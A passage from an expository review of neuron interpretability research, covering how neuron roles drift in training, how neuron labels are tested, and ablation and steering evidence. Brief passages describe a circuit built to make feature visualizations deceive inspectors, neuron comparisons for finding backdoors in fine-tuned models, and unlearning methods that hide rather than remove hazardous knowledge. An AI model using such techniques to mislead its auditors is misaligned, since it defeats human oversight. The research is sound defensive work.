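| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
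| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for particular fragments gave way to detectors for grammatical groups, and this shift continued after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some early features worked in only one language, such as a detector for English main verbs. By the end of training, the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped more, although Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of them. Three checkpoints are too few to show whether any of these changes was gradual or abrupt. The effects are also estimates from gradients, and people labelled the features by hand.

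### Which neurons matter

A crosscoder feature can be spread over many neurons, so these results don't show whether individual neurons keep their roles. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tracked neurons directly in two open models, OLMoE and OpenMoE. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP consists of many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers scored a neuron's importance for a type of text, such as mathematics or medicine, by the size of what it adds to the residual stream:

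importance = ‖d‖ · √(Σₜ [p(t)·a(t)]²)

Here d is the neuron's output vector, a(t) is its activation on token t, and p(t) is the router's weight for the neuron's expert. They then ranked the neurons at each checkpoint and measured how closely the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical order.

| Median rank correlation during pretraining | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, neighbouring checkpoints | 0.99 | 0.92 |
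| Neurons, neighbouring checkpoints | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The changes in the neuron rankings accumulate, and the correlation between the rankings at the first and last pretraining checkpoints was only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE. Yet after 20 billion tokens, different samples of the same type of text already shared far more of their top neurons than samples of different types did, and this stayed true. So the model was specialised by subject early on, but the neurons that ranked highest for each subject kept changing.

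Rankings changed much less after pretraining. The largest later change came during supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. The correlation across that step was 0.97 in OLMoE but 0.85 in Instella, a third model. The stages after that barely changed the rankings, which fits the evidence that fine-tuning is close to lazy training. But the score measures only how much a neuron contributes, so a neuron could keep its meaning while its rank falls.

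*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a model trained on code: the neurons that carry its behaviour keep changing after the behaviour has settled. It also describes a study of 906 facts in OLMo-7B. Between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart, the top 1% of neurons for these facts overlapped by at most 10.2%, which is low, though ten times the overlap expected by chance.

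Other neurons are more stable. In five versions of GPT-2 Small, over 80% of the universal neurons (those with close counterparts in models trained from other random seeds) were still universal 200,000 steps later. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that they persisted least in the middle layers and more often later in training. In Pythia-410M, the number of neurons involved in verb agreement fell from 555 to a few dozen after accuracy stabilized, and most of those remained involved.

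These results are compatible because the studies select neurons differently. Universal neurons are a small and unusually clear group. The code study took the top 7,373 neurons from a graded ranking, so a small shift near the cut-off can change which neurons are included.

### How a neuron comes to have several responses

Tracking a neuron through training could also show how it came to respond to two different things, which can't be determined from the finished network. Neuron 136 in ResNet-50, for example, responds to both snow and dogs. Perhaps it learned snow first, pictures of dogs in snow then activated it, and gradient descent added some of the dogs' features to its weights. Cammarata describes neurons growing offshoots in this way. Or the two responses may have developed separately, with no connection between snow and dogs, and the final weights could still be the same.

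The order in which a neuron acquires two meanings wouldn't show whether one grew out of the other. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, a neuron can acquire two modes at different times even though neither grew out of the other. A more informative test would measure, at closely spaced checkpoints, how much a dog adds to the neuron's response in snow and on grass. If the dog response grew from the snow response, it should appear in snow first.

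None of the measurements above does this. Takahashi and colleagues followed entry 894's response to one word, and importance scores don't record what a neuron responds to. A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation for all checkpoints, so if a neuron's response widened from snow to include dogs, the crosscoder would probably show a second feature appearing later. An experiment could separate the two histories more directly by returning to a checkpoint from before the neuron responded to dogs and continuing training without pictures of dogs in snow. If the neuron still came to respond to dogs, that response could not have depended on the two appearing together.

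## How can a neuron's label be tested?

If neuron 136 is a snow neuron, it should activate for snow and not for anything else. The images that activate it most can't test this prediction, because the label was based on them. They also leave out the neuron's weaker activations, and they all come from one dataset. A proper test needs new inputs and a score that falls when the label is wrong.

### One neuron, three labels

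The choice of dataset can completely change a neuron's label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and looked at which ones most activated neurons in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set looks consistent, so a researcher with only one dataset would have had little reason to doubt the label.

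Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in only 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions.

The likely reason is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster at the far end differs from one dataset to another. Some directions did behave consistently. In about 1.6% of pairings of a neuron with a common token, far more than chance would produce, the token became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose.

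The "neurons" in this study are entries in BERT's residual stream, where the axes are nearly arbitrary, so it isn't surprising that random directions did as well as neurons. MLP neurons may be more meaningful. The study still shows that a direction's top examples can look convincing even when the direction has no special meaning.

### Precision and recall

A neuron can fail to match its label by firing on other things, which lowers its precision (the share of its detections that are correct), or by staying silent when the concept is present, which lowers its recall (the share of true cases it detects). Both measures depend on the cut-off above which the neuron counts as active. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured them for AlexNet, using 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. Earlier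 work had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images showed the same object. One AlexNet unit easily meets that standard for Monarch butterflies, which appear in 59 of its top 60 images, a precision of 98%. However, the collection contains 1,241 Monarch butterflies, so the unit's recall at this cut-off is only 5%. Seventy-two of the butterflies did not activate it at all.

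A lower cut-off catches more monarch butterflies but also lets in more of the other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the cut-off with the largest gap between the share of monarchs above it and the share of other images above it. The largest gap was 0.82, yet about 99% of the images above that cut-off showed something else. Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the collection, so even a small share of the other images greatly outnumbers them.

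A gap of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, which is higher than the 85.6% that Bau and colleagues reported for their aeroplane unit. A high balanced accuracy therefore does not show that a unit's activity usually indicates the concept.

Comparing averages can mislead in a similar way. One common selectivity score is

(μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

where μ_A is the average activation on the class and μ_other is the average on everything else. The butterfly unit scores 0.92. Its average is 39.2 on butterflies, which implies an average of only about 1.6 on other images. But that low average combines nearly 600,000 zeros with about 120,000 positive activations.

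Gale and colleagues also examined the units that Network Dissection had ranked as the best bus detectors in three newer networks. Buses made up less than 75% of the top 60 images in each network, and one network had no buses in its top 60. The researchers concluded that image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. That conclusion is too strong, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a unit's response to a bus in the background of a street scene counts as a false alarm. A unit that responds to orange wings with black veins could also have a clear meaning without detecting every Monarch. But the researchers are right that high precision on 60 images is not enough to call a unit a detector.

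### Which scores catch a bad label?

Researchers have used many different scores to test labels, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) expresses 18 of them in a common form. For a given set of inputs, let a be the list of the neuron's activations and c a list with a 1 for each input where the concept is present and a 0 for each input where it is absent. Each score is a formula s(a, c) that measures how well the two lists match.

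The researchers proposed two checks. The missing-labels check changes a random half of the 1s in c to 0s, which simulates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels check changes random 0s to 1s until the number of 1s doubles, which simulates a label that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 100 images that contain its concept, out of 100,000. The table shows what happens to several scores.

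| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes because almost all images lack the concept and don't activate the neuron. In tests on real and simulated neurons, only five of the 18 scores passed both checks: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines the results at every cut-off. Most failures occurred because the scores handle rare concepts badly.

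These results count against two common practices. The first is showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether the label fits, which measures only precision. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this quantity recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.) This test can't reject a label that is too broad, since "animal" fits every top image of a neuron for dogs. The second is scoring labels by correlation on inputs that include many top examples. Correlation passes both checks on randomly chosen inputs but fails the extra-labels check when half the inputs are top examples. Bills and colleagues computed their simulation scores on a similar mixture, and Choi and colleagues used an even larger share of top examples, so both sets of scores probably favour labels that are too broad.

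Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores mainly on neurons whose correct label is known, such as those in a classifier's output layer. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best, at 0.88. F1 and intersection over union both reached 0.81, and correlation computed on the mixture of top and random inputs reached only 0.66. Hidden neurons may be harder to judge because some may have no correct label in the list.

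### Testing descriptions by prediction and intervention

A neuron's description can get a high simulation score despite many errors. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* sampled 300 GPT-2 neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions had scored at least 0.8, putting them in the top 0.6%. For each description, a language model wrote sentences containing words or phrases that fitted it. The researchers also searched ordinary text for phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

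Only 64% of the phrases that fitted a neuron's description activated that neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fitted its description. In one test sentence, a neuron described as responding to days of the week did not activate on "Thursday". The test is demanding because any positive activation counts, however weak. A description might be more accurate for strong activations alone.

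The researchers explain how a wrong description can still get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used five top excerpts and five random ones. If "2001" appears in one excerpt in 1,000, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random ones contains it, so the test would almost never reveal the mistake. Choosing test phrases from the description makes such a mistake easy to find.

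The researchers then tested whether the neurons carry the concepts in their descriptions. For example, GPT-2 can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers tried swaps like this on groups of neurons with related descriptions, using tasks that depended on numbers, verbs, times and places.

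Changing neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen ones on every task except the one involving numbers. Changing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant tokens had much more effect. So some neurons carried the information, but the descriptions identified them poorly. Changing a single neuron was not enough in any of the tasks tested.

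### Can people predict what a neuron will do?

People can also test a label, or the images behind it, by predicting the neuron's response to a new input. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw reference images for a unit in GoogLeNet and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. Some references were synthetic images made by feature visualization, and others were photographs from ImageNet.

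Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed only when they didn't know the answer, they would have known it in about 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than other people, and units chosen for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones.

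Synthetic images therefore help, but less than ordinary photographs do. The comparison somewhat favours photographs, since the new images came from the same dataset. But most people who look at feature visualizations want to know how a network processes photographs, so the test is fair for that purpose.

The task was also as easy as possible, because one of the two photographs was among those in the dataset that activated the unit most strongly and the other was among those that activated it least. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) varied the difficulty and compared nine networks, using 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. On the easy task, participants were right about 80% of the time with photographs, whichever network the unit came from. When the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th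 percentile instead of the top, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic images it fell nearly to chance. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do, so the participants understood only a small part of the unit's range.

Zimmermann and colleagues thought larger networks might have more readable units, since with more units, each one could represent fewer things. They found that neither larger networks nor more training data made units more readable. The two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly below GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. However, the largest network had only 89 million weights, so the study can't rule out a change in much larger ones.

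### Synthetic images that deceive

Someone who controls a network can make its feature visualizations show almost anything. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small circuit to GoogLeNet. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A separate classifier E outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the noisy or synthetic images that occur during feature visualization. With k a very large number, the circuit computes

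B = ReLU(D − kE)
C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

For a photograph, E = 1, so B is zero and the new unit A equals F, which responds to feathers. During feature visualization, E = 0, so C is zero, A equals D, and the search produces an image of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the visualizations of every unit in the last layer this way, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they used a different method to make all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same visualization, with no loss of accuracy.

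Few networks contain circuits built to deceive, so the researchers also tested whether synthetic images for a class activate the same hidden units in an unaltered GoogLeNet as photographs of that class. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthetic cat image were no more similar to those for cat photographs than the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in later layers. This test used visualizations of output units, so it doesn't show that the synthetic images for an early curve detector are equally unrepresentative.

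They also proved a limit on what the method can guarantee. Suppose we know which images give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If we guess that every other activation is halfway between them, we will never be wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of using the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error. For example, one neuron might stay near its lowest activation on every image except the one that activates it most, while another might stay near its highest on every image except the one that activates it least. Both could have the same extremes.

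The proof shows that visualizations need support from other evidence, but it concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that they usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses about a neuron, not to confirm them.

### What a label must beat

A good score means little if a meaningless direction or an untrained network can match it. Whether random directions match neurons depends on the layer and the test. In BERT's residual stream, random directions produced as many patterns as neurons did, similar to what Szegedy and colleagues reported for image networks in 2013. But in Network Dissection's rotation test on AlexNet, random directions matched far fewer concepts than neurons did. A label is therefore more informative if its neuron scores higher than random directions on the same test.

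Untrained networks can be a surprisingly hard baseline to beat. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each item in an SAE's dictionary, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in a text matched the item's activations. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained network. For the smallest model, the descriptions scored better for the trained network.

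Random networks can do well on this test because they preserve information about the input. A random network always turns the same token into the same starting vector, so an SAE can find an item for that token and its description will be accurate. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, scores fell almost to chance. The items from random networks also tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, even in late layers, whereas items from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. An accurate label for a single word is therefore weak evidence of feature learning, and an accurate label for something more abstract is stronger.

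In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept them close to random starting values, and trained the rest. The descriptions then scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. But some of these baselines could still learn a lot. In one version, each item's direction could move until its cosine with the starting direction was 0.8, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of one model they used typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The result is better evidence that the scores are insensitive than that SAEs learn nothing.

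A third baseline pairs descriptions with the wrong neurons. In the GPT-2 study, GPT-4's descriptions had an average F1 of 0.56 for their own neurons and 0.00 for random ones, so they did capture something about their neurons. But when the researchers trained a classifier on 16 neurons at a time, neurons with relevant descriptions scored 0.73 and random neurons scored 0.69. Without the random neurons for comparison, 0.73 would have looked like much better evidence for the descriptions.

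### How to judge a published label

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) trained an image network to recognise ten kinds of scene and labelled 64 neurons in a late layer. They then searched Google for images of each label and counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of those images activated the neuron. Thirty-two neurons passed. Neuron 43, labelled "skyscraper", fired on 100% of the skyscraper images, but apparently also on about 67% of the images for other labels.

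1. Check where the test inputs came from. They should be new, come from more than one source, and cover the neuron's whole range. Google's results for "skyscraper" probably show skyscrapers more clearly than ordinary photographs do, so neuron 43's recall may be lower elsewhere.
2. Work out both precision and recall, using a realistic frequency for the concept. If one image in ten shows a skyscraper, neuron 43 fires correctly on 10% of all images and incorrectly on about 60%, so its precision is only about 14%. Neuron 47, labelled "crosswalk", has a lower recall of 81% but fires on only 23% of other images. At the same frequency, its precision would be about 28%.
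3. Try other cut-offs. Neuron 43's median activation was 2.94 on skyscraper images and 0.81 on others, so a higher cut-off might improve its precision at some cost in recall.
4. Try broader and narrower labels. If most of the other images that activate neuron 43 show buildings, "building" may be a better label than "skyscraper".
5. Run the same test on random mixtures of the neurons, on an untrained copy of the network, and with the labels shuffled between neurons. Skyscrapers are one of the ten scene types this network learned to recognise, so many directions in a late layer may respond to them.
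6. If the label is meant to predict what will happen when someone changes the neuron, change the neuron and see. Precision and recall can't answer that question.

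## Does the network use what the neuron responds to?

Suppose a neuron activates for every skyscraper and for nothing else, but all its weights to the next layer are zero. The label "skyscraper" would be accurate, yet the network would give the same answers without the neuron. High precision and recall therefore support only claim (a), that the neuron responds selectively to a concept. To support claim (b), that the network uses this response as the concept, researchers have to change the neuron and see whether the output changes.

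Training makes such an extreme case unlikely, because the gradient of the loss reaches a neuron's input weights only through the neuron's effect on the output. But some neurons are selective by chance before training, and later layers may come to rely on other neurons that carry the same information.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Timo Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must activate for instances of the concept (co-activation), and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction (functional role). He argues that networks probably learn some human concepts but that single units don't represent them, mainly because the evidence for functional role is weak.

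### Ablation and steering

It matters whether an ablation sets a neuron to zero or to its average, as two imaginary neurons show:

| Neuron | Change if set to zero | Change if set to its average |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 0 on 95% of inputs and 10 on the rest (average 0.5) | None on 95% of inputs, −10 on the rest | +0.5 on 95% of inputs, −9.5 on the rest |
| Outputs between 9 and 11 on every input (average 10) | −9 to −11 on every input | Between −1 and +1 |

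Setting the second neuron to zero removes a large, nearly constant signal that later layers have adjusted to. This can cause errors even if nothing uses the neuron's small variations, so replacing its activation with its average is a fairer test. The first neuron is normally at zero, so using its average adds a small false signal on most inputs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two methods on image networks and found that using averages did more damage. They ablated many units at once, so the false signals may have added up.

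A network may use a neuron even if ablating it has no effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that different units can represent the same feature, which protects a network against losing one of them. If two neurons detect snow and later layers need only one, only removing both will change the network's output.

Steering changes a neuron's activation to test whether the neuron can influence the output as its label predicts. In a language model, raising the activation by c adds c·d to the residual stream, where d is the neuron's output vector. The new activation may be far outside its usual range, so steering doesn't show how much the network relies on the neuron in ordinary use.

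### Overall accuracy and particular classes

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than others. They scored each unit's selectivity with the formula that gave the butterfly unit 0.92, comparing the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most with its average on the other classes. Then they set units to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose.

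In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units again mattered no more than others.

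Other results seemed to count against selective units. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them might mislead researchers.

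Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment on other networks but measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet that recognised 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, though no unit lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

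The two sets of results fit together because overall accuracy is an average over classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 30 points and doesn't affect the other 364, overall accuracy falls by 30/365, or about 0.08 points. If removing another unit lowers accuracy on every class by half a point, overall accuracy also falls by half a point. The first, more selective unit has less effect on overall accuracy even though one class depends on it heavily. Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units from their networks reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more.

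Averaging hides less in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, which have only ten classes, so a 30-point loss in accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by 3 points. Morcos and colleagues also measured selectivity only for whole classes, and warned that their results might not apply to selectivity for features. A neuron that detects beds, for example, is useful for recognizing both bedrooms and youth hostels, so it may not be very selective for either class.

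The largest of 365 per-class drops will look sizeable even if the drops are mostly noise. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations and removed random directions instead of units. Removing random directions did less damage to the worst-hit classes than removing real units did, so noise doesn't explain the whole effect.

They also tested whether a unit's match to visual concepts helps predict which class removing the unit harms most. A simple classifier trained on three copies of the network picked the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of the units in two other copies. This supports (b), because what a unit responds to helps predict what the network uses it for.

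### Removing the units behind a scene

In 2020, Bau and colleagues studied VGG-16, another network trained to recognise scenes. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone harmed recognition of a given scene. They then removed the top units together and tested the network on new images, so that chance results in the ranking wouldn't inflate the damage. For ski resorts, the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The ski resort scores below measure how well the network tells ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

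| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Assuming the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, it recognised about 63% of ski resorts with all its units, 28% without the top four, and 7% without the top 20. Results were similar for the other scenes. Removing the top 20 units for each scene lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

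Twenty units therefore account for most of the network's ability to recognise a scene. This is strong evidence that the network relies on them, but weaker evidence that it uses them to represent concepts, because the researchers chose the units whose removal did the most damage. A better test would be to choose units for the concept they match and then predict what changing them will do.

### Adding and removing objects in generated pictures

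Bau and colleagues ran this kind of test on a network that generates pictures of churches. They zeroed the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

They also took the 20 units that best matched doors and set them to a high activation at one location at a time. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there had been a window, but almost never in trees or the sky. Each new door's size and style suited its building, even though the activations were the same every time. The units' effect therefore depends on the rest of the picture. This is better evidence for (b) than a fall in accuracy, because the researchers chose the units for their concept and the predicted object appeared or disappeared.

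But nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees. *GAN Dissection* (2018), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a similar limit in a network that generates images of conference rooms. Switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but chairs only became smaller and sparser. The researchers suggest that the network has learned that conference rooms always contain chairs. Alternatively, more than 20 units may help to draw them.

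### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation shows what a finished network depends on, but not whether selective units help a network perform well in the first place. According to Freiesleben's account, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this by adding a term to the loss, which in outline becomes

total loss = ordinary loss − α × average class selectivity

Training with a positive α rewards selectivity, and training with a negative α penalises it. Networks trained to be more selective were less accurate, and penalising selectivity could raise accuracy. In a follow-up, less selective networks were more robust to natural changes to images, while more selective ones were more robust to some deliberate attacks.

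This is good evidence that networks don't need class-selective units to be accurate. It doesn't show that a network with such units doesn't use them, because a penalty on selectivity produces a different network, which can learn another way of doing the task. The bed unit matters in the AlexNet that contains it, even if another network could recognise bedrooms without one.

### Do these results meet Freiesleben's conditions?

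Freiesleben finds the ablation results of Zhou and colleagues unconvincing. He says the typical loss in class accuracy is around 8%, and that the 50-point loss is an extreme case. Network Dissection had matched up to 37 units in a ResNet to aeroplanes, and he infers that removing all of them would probably only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect aeroplanes.

That inference is doubtful, because removing a group can do far more damage than the effects of single units suggest. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most damaging units for a class, its accuracy fell by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random groups made almost no difference. In VGG-16, removing 20 units reduced recognition of a scene almost to chance. Neither experiment removed every unit that matched an object, so neither tests the aeroplane example directly.

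Freiesleben ends by asking for a network in which individual units co-activate with human concepts and removing those units destroys the concepts' role in the prediction. The tree and door units come closest to meeting this challenge. He considers generative networks more promising than classifiers and calls the work on them a strong step in the right direction. But even 20 tree units together account for only about half of the trees, so on a strict reading he is right that single units seldom represent a concept by themselves. Many selective units still contribute to the network's answers, and groups of them can meet both conditions fairly well. His functional-role condition also works better for groups, because if two snow neurons are interchangeable, removing only one leaves the other to do the same job.

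### Detecting and steering with single neurons in language models

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons as practical tools in open language models. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons by what activates them and what their output vectors contribute to the model's output, without labelled examples or extra training.

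These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as trained methods did. A neuron could be an excellent detector even if nothing later in the network used it, so detection supports only (a). Steering is evidence that the neuron's output vector can influence the model in the expected way, which is part of (b).

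Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tested this on models with known hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find these behaviours. It also indicated that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, which fits the evidence that fine-tuning is close to lazy training. Most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge from a model appeared to hide it instead.

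In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the same researchers found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent related concepts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the output towards "John" both for prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels and for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Choi and colleagues' method gave this neuron a label that doesn't mention John, so the label would be a poor guide to the neuron's role in either answer.

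### What steering can't show

A steering effect may hold only at one strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but together steer towards an unrelated one. Successful steering at one strength therefore doesn't establish what a direction means at others. He trained these vectors to behave this way, so they aren't evidence that ordinary neurons do.

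Large pushes can have strange effects. *Neuron Persona Library*, a website about the open model Qwen3-8B, gives the model's replies to "Who are you?" with each of its 442,368 neurons pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be something other than an AI. For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

That evidence is too weak to call this a smallpox neuron. The added vector was initially 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector, and the researchers shortened it only when the reply was incoherent. They also used only one question. To find out how much these replies reveal about neurons, one would need to add equally long vectors in random directions and count the personas they produce.

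Features with similar descriptions can also have different effects. In May 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features from a learned dictionary. The features in each group had similar-looking descriptions, but only one steered the model's answer to a given prompt. For the question of what colour a sapphire is, three features looked as if they might represent blue, and their connections to later features helped to identify the one that steered the answer. A description based on a feature's top examples and immediate output can therefore leave out what determines its effect.

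### Should neurons with no effect have descriptions?

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, argue that describing every neuron is a mistake. Networks contain redundant neurons that don't contribute to decisions, and a description of one can make people think the network relies on something it doesn't use.

Their method therefore keeps a neuron only if the ratio of the 99th percentile of its activations to their median is high. It then proposes concepts from the images that activate the neuron most, generates new pictures of each concept, and checks how often they activate the neuron. For neuron 162 in a ResNet-18, pictures of "curly dense coat" activated it 98% of the time, but pictures of "small round beards" did so only 26% of the time. In ResNet-50, the method's concepts averaged 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method.

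This is a useful test of labels, but it doesn't identify the neurons that affect decisions. A high ratio shows that a neuron is usually quiet and occasionally very active, which could be true of a neuron with no outgoing weights. The generated pictures change the input, so they test (a), not (b). Measuring the effect would have been easy in the layer of ResNet-50 that Ji and colleagues studied, because it feeds directly into the class scores. Setting a neuron there to zero lowers each score by exactly the neuron's activation times its weight to that class.

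Leaving out neurons that have no effect makes sense for explaining a decision, but less sense for detecting harmful text, since a detector doesn't need to influence the model. It is also hard to be sure a neuron has no effect. The bed unit hardly matters if judged by overall accuracy, and two interchangeable neurons will each seem useless if removed alone.

A neuron can also matter on some inputs and not on others. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a recent Qwen model to zero each time it ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a description of a neuron should first cover its strong activations, whether positive or negative. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small rise could hide serious damage to a particular ability, just as overall accuracy hid the damage to the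 recognition of youth hostels.

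## Why do many neurons respond to unrelated things?

Many neurons that affect a network's output have no short description, because the inputs that activate them seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The best-known explanation for such polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, but this explanation is disputed. A neuron can also become polysemantic in a layer that has more neurons than features.

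### More features than neurons

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in 2022 with a toy model whose features they chose themselves. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden units, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

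h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

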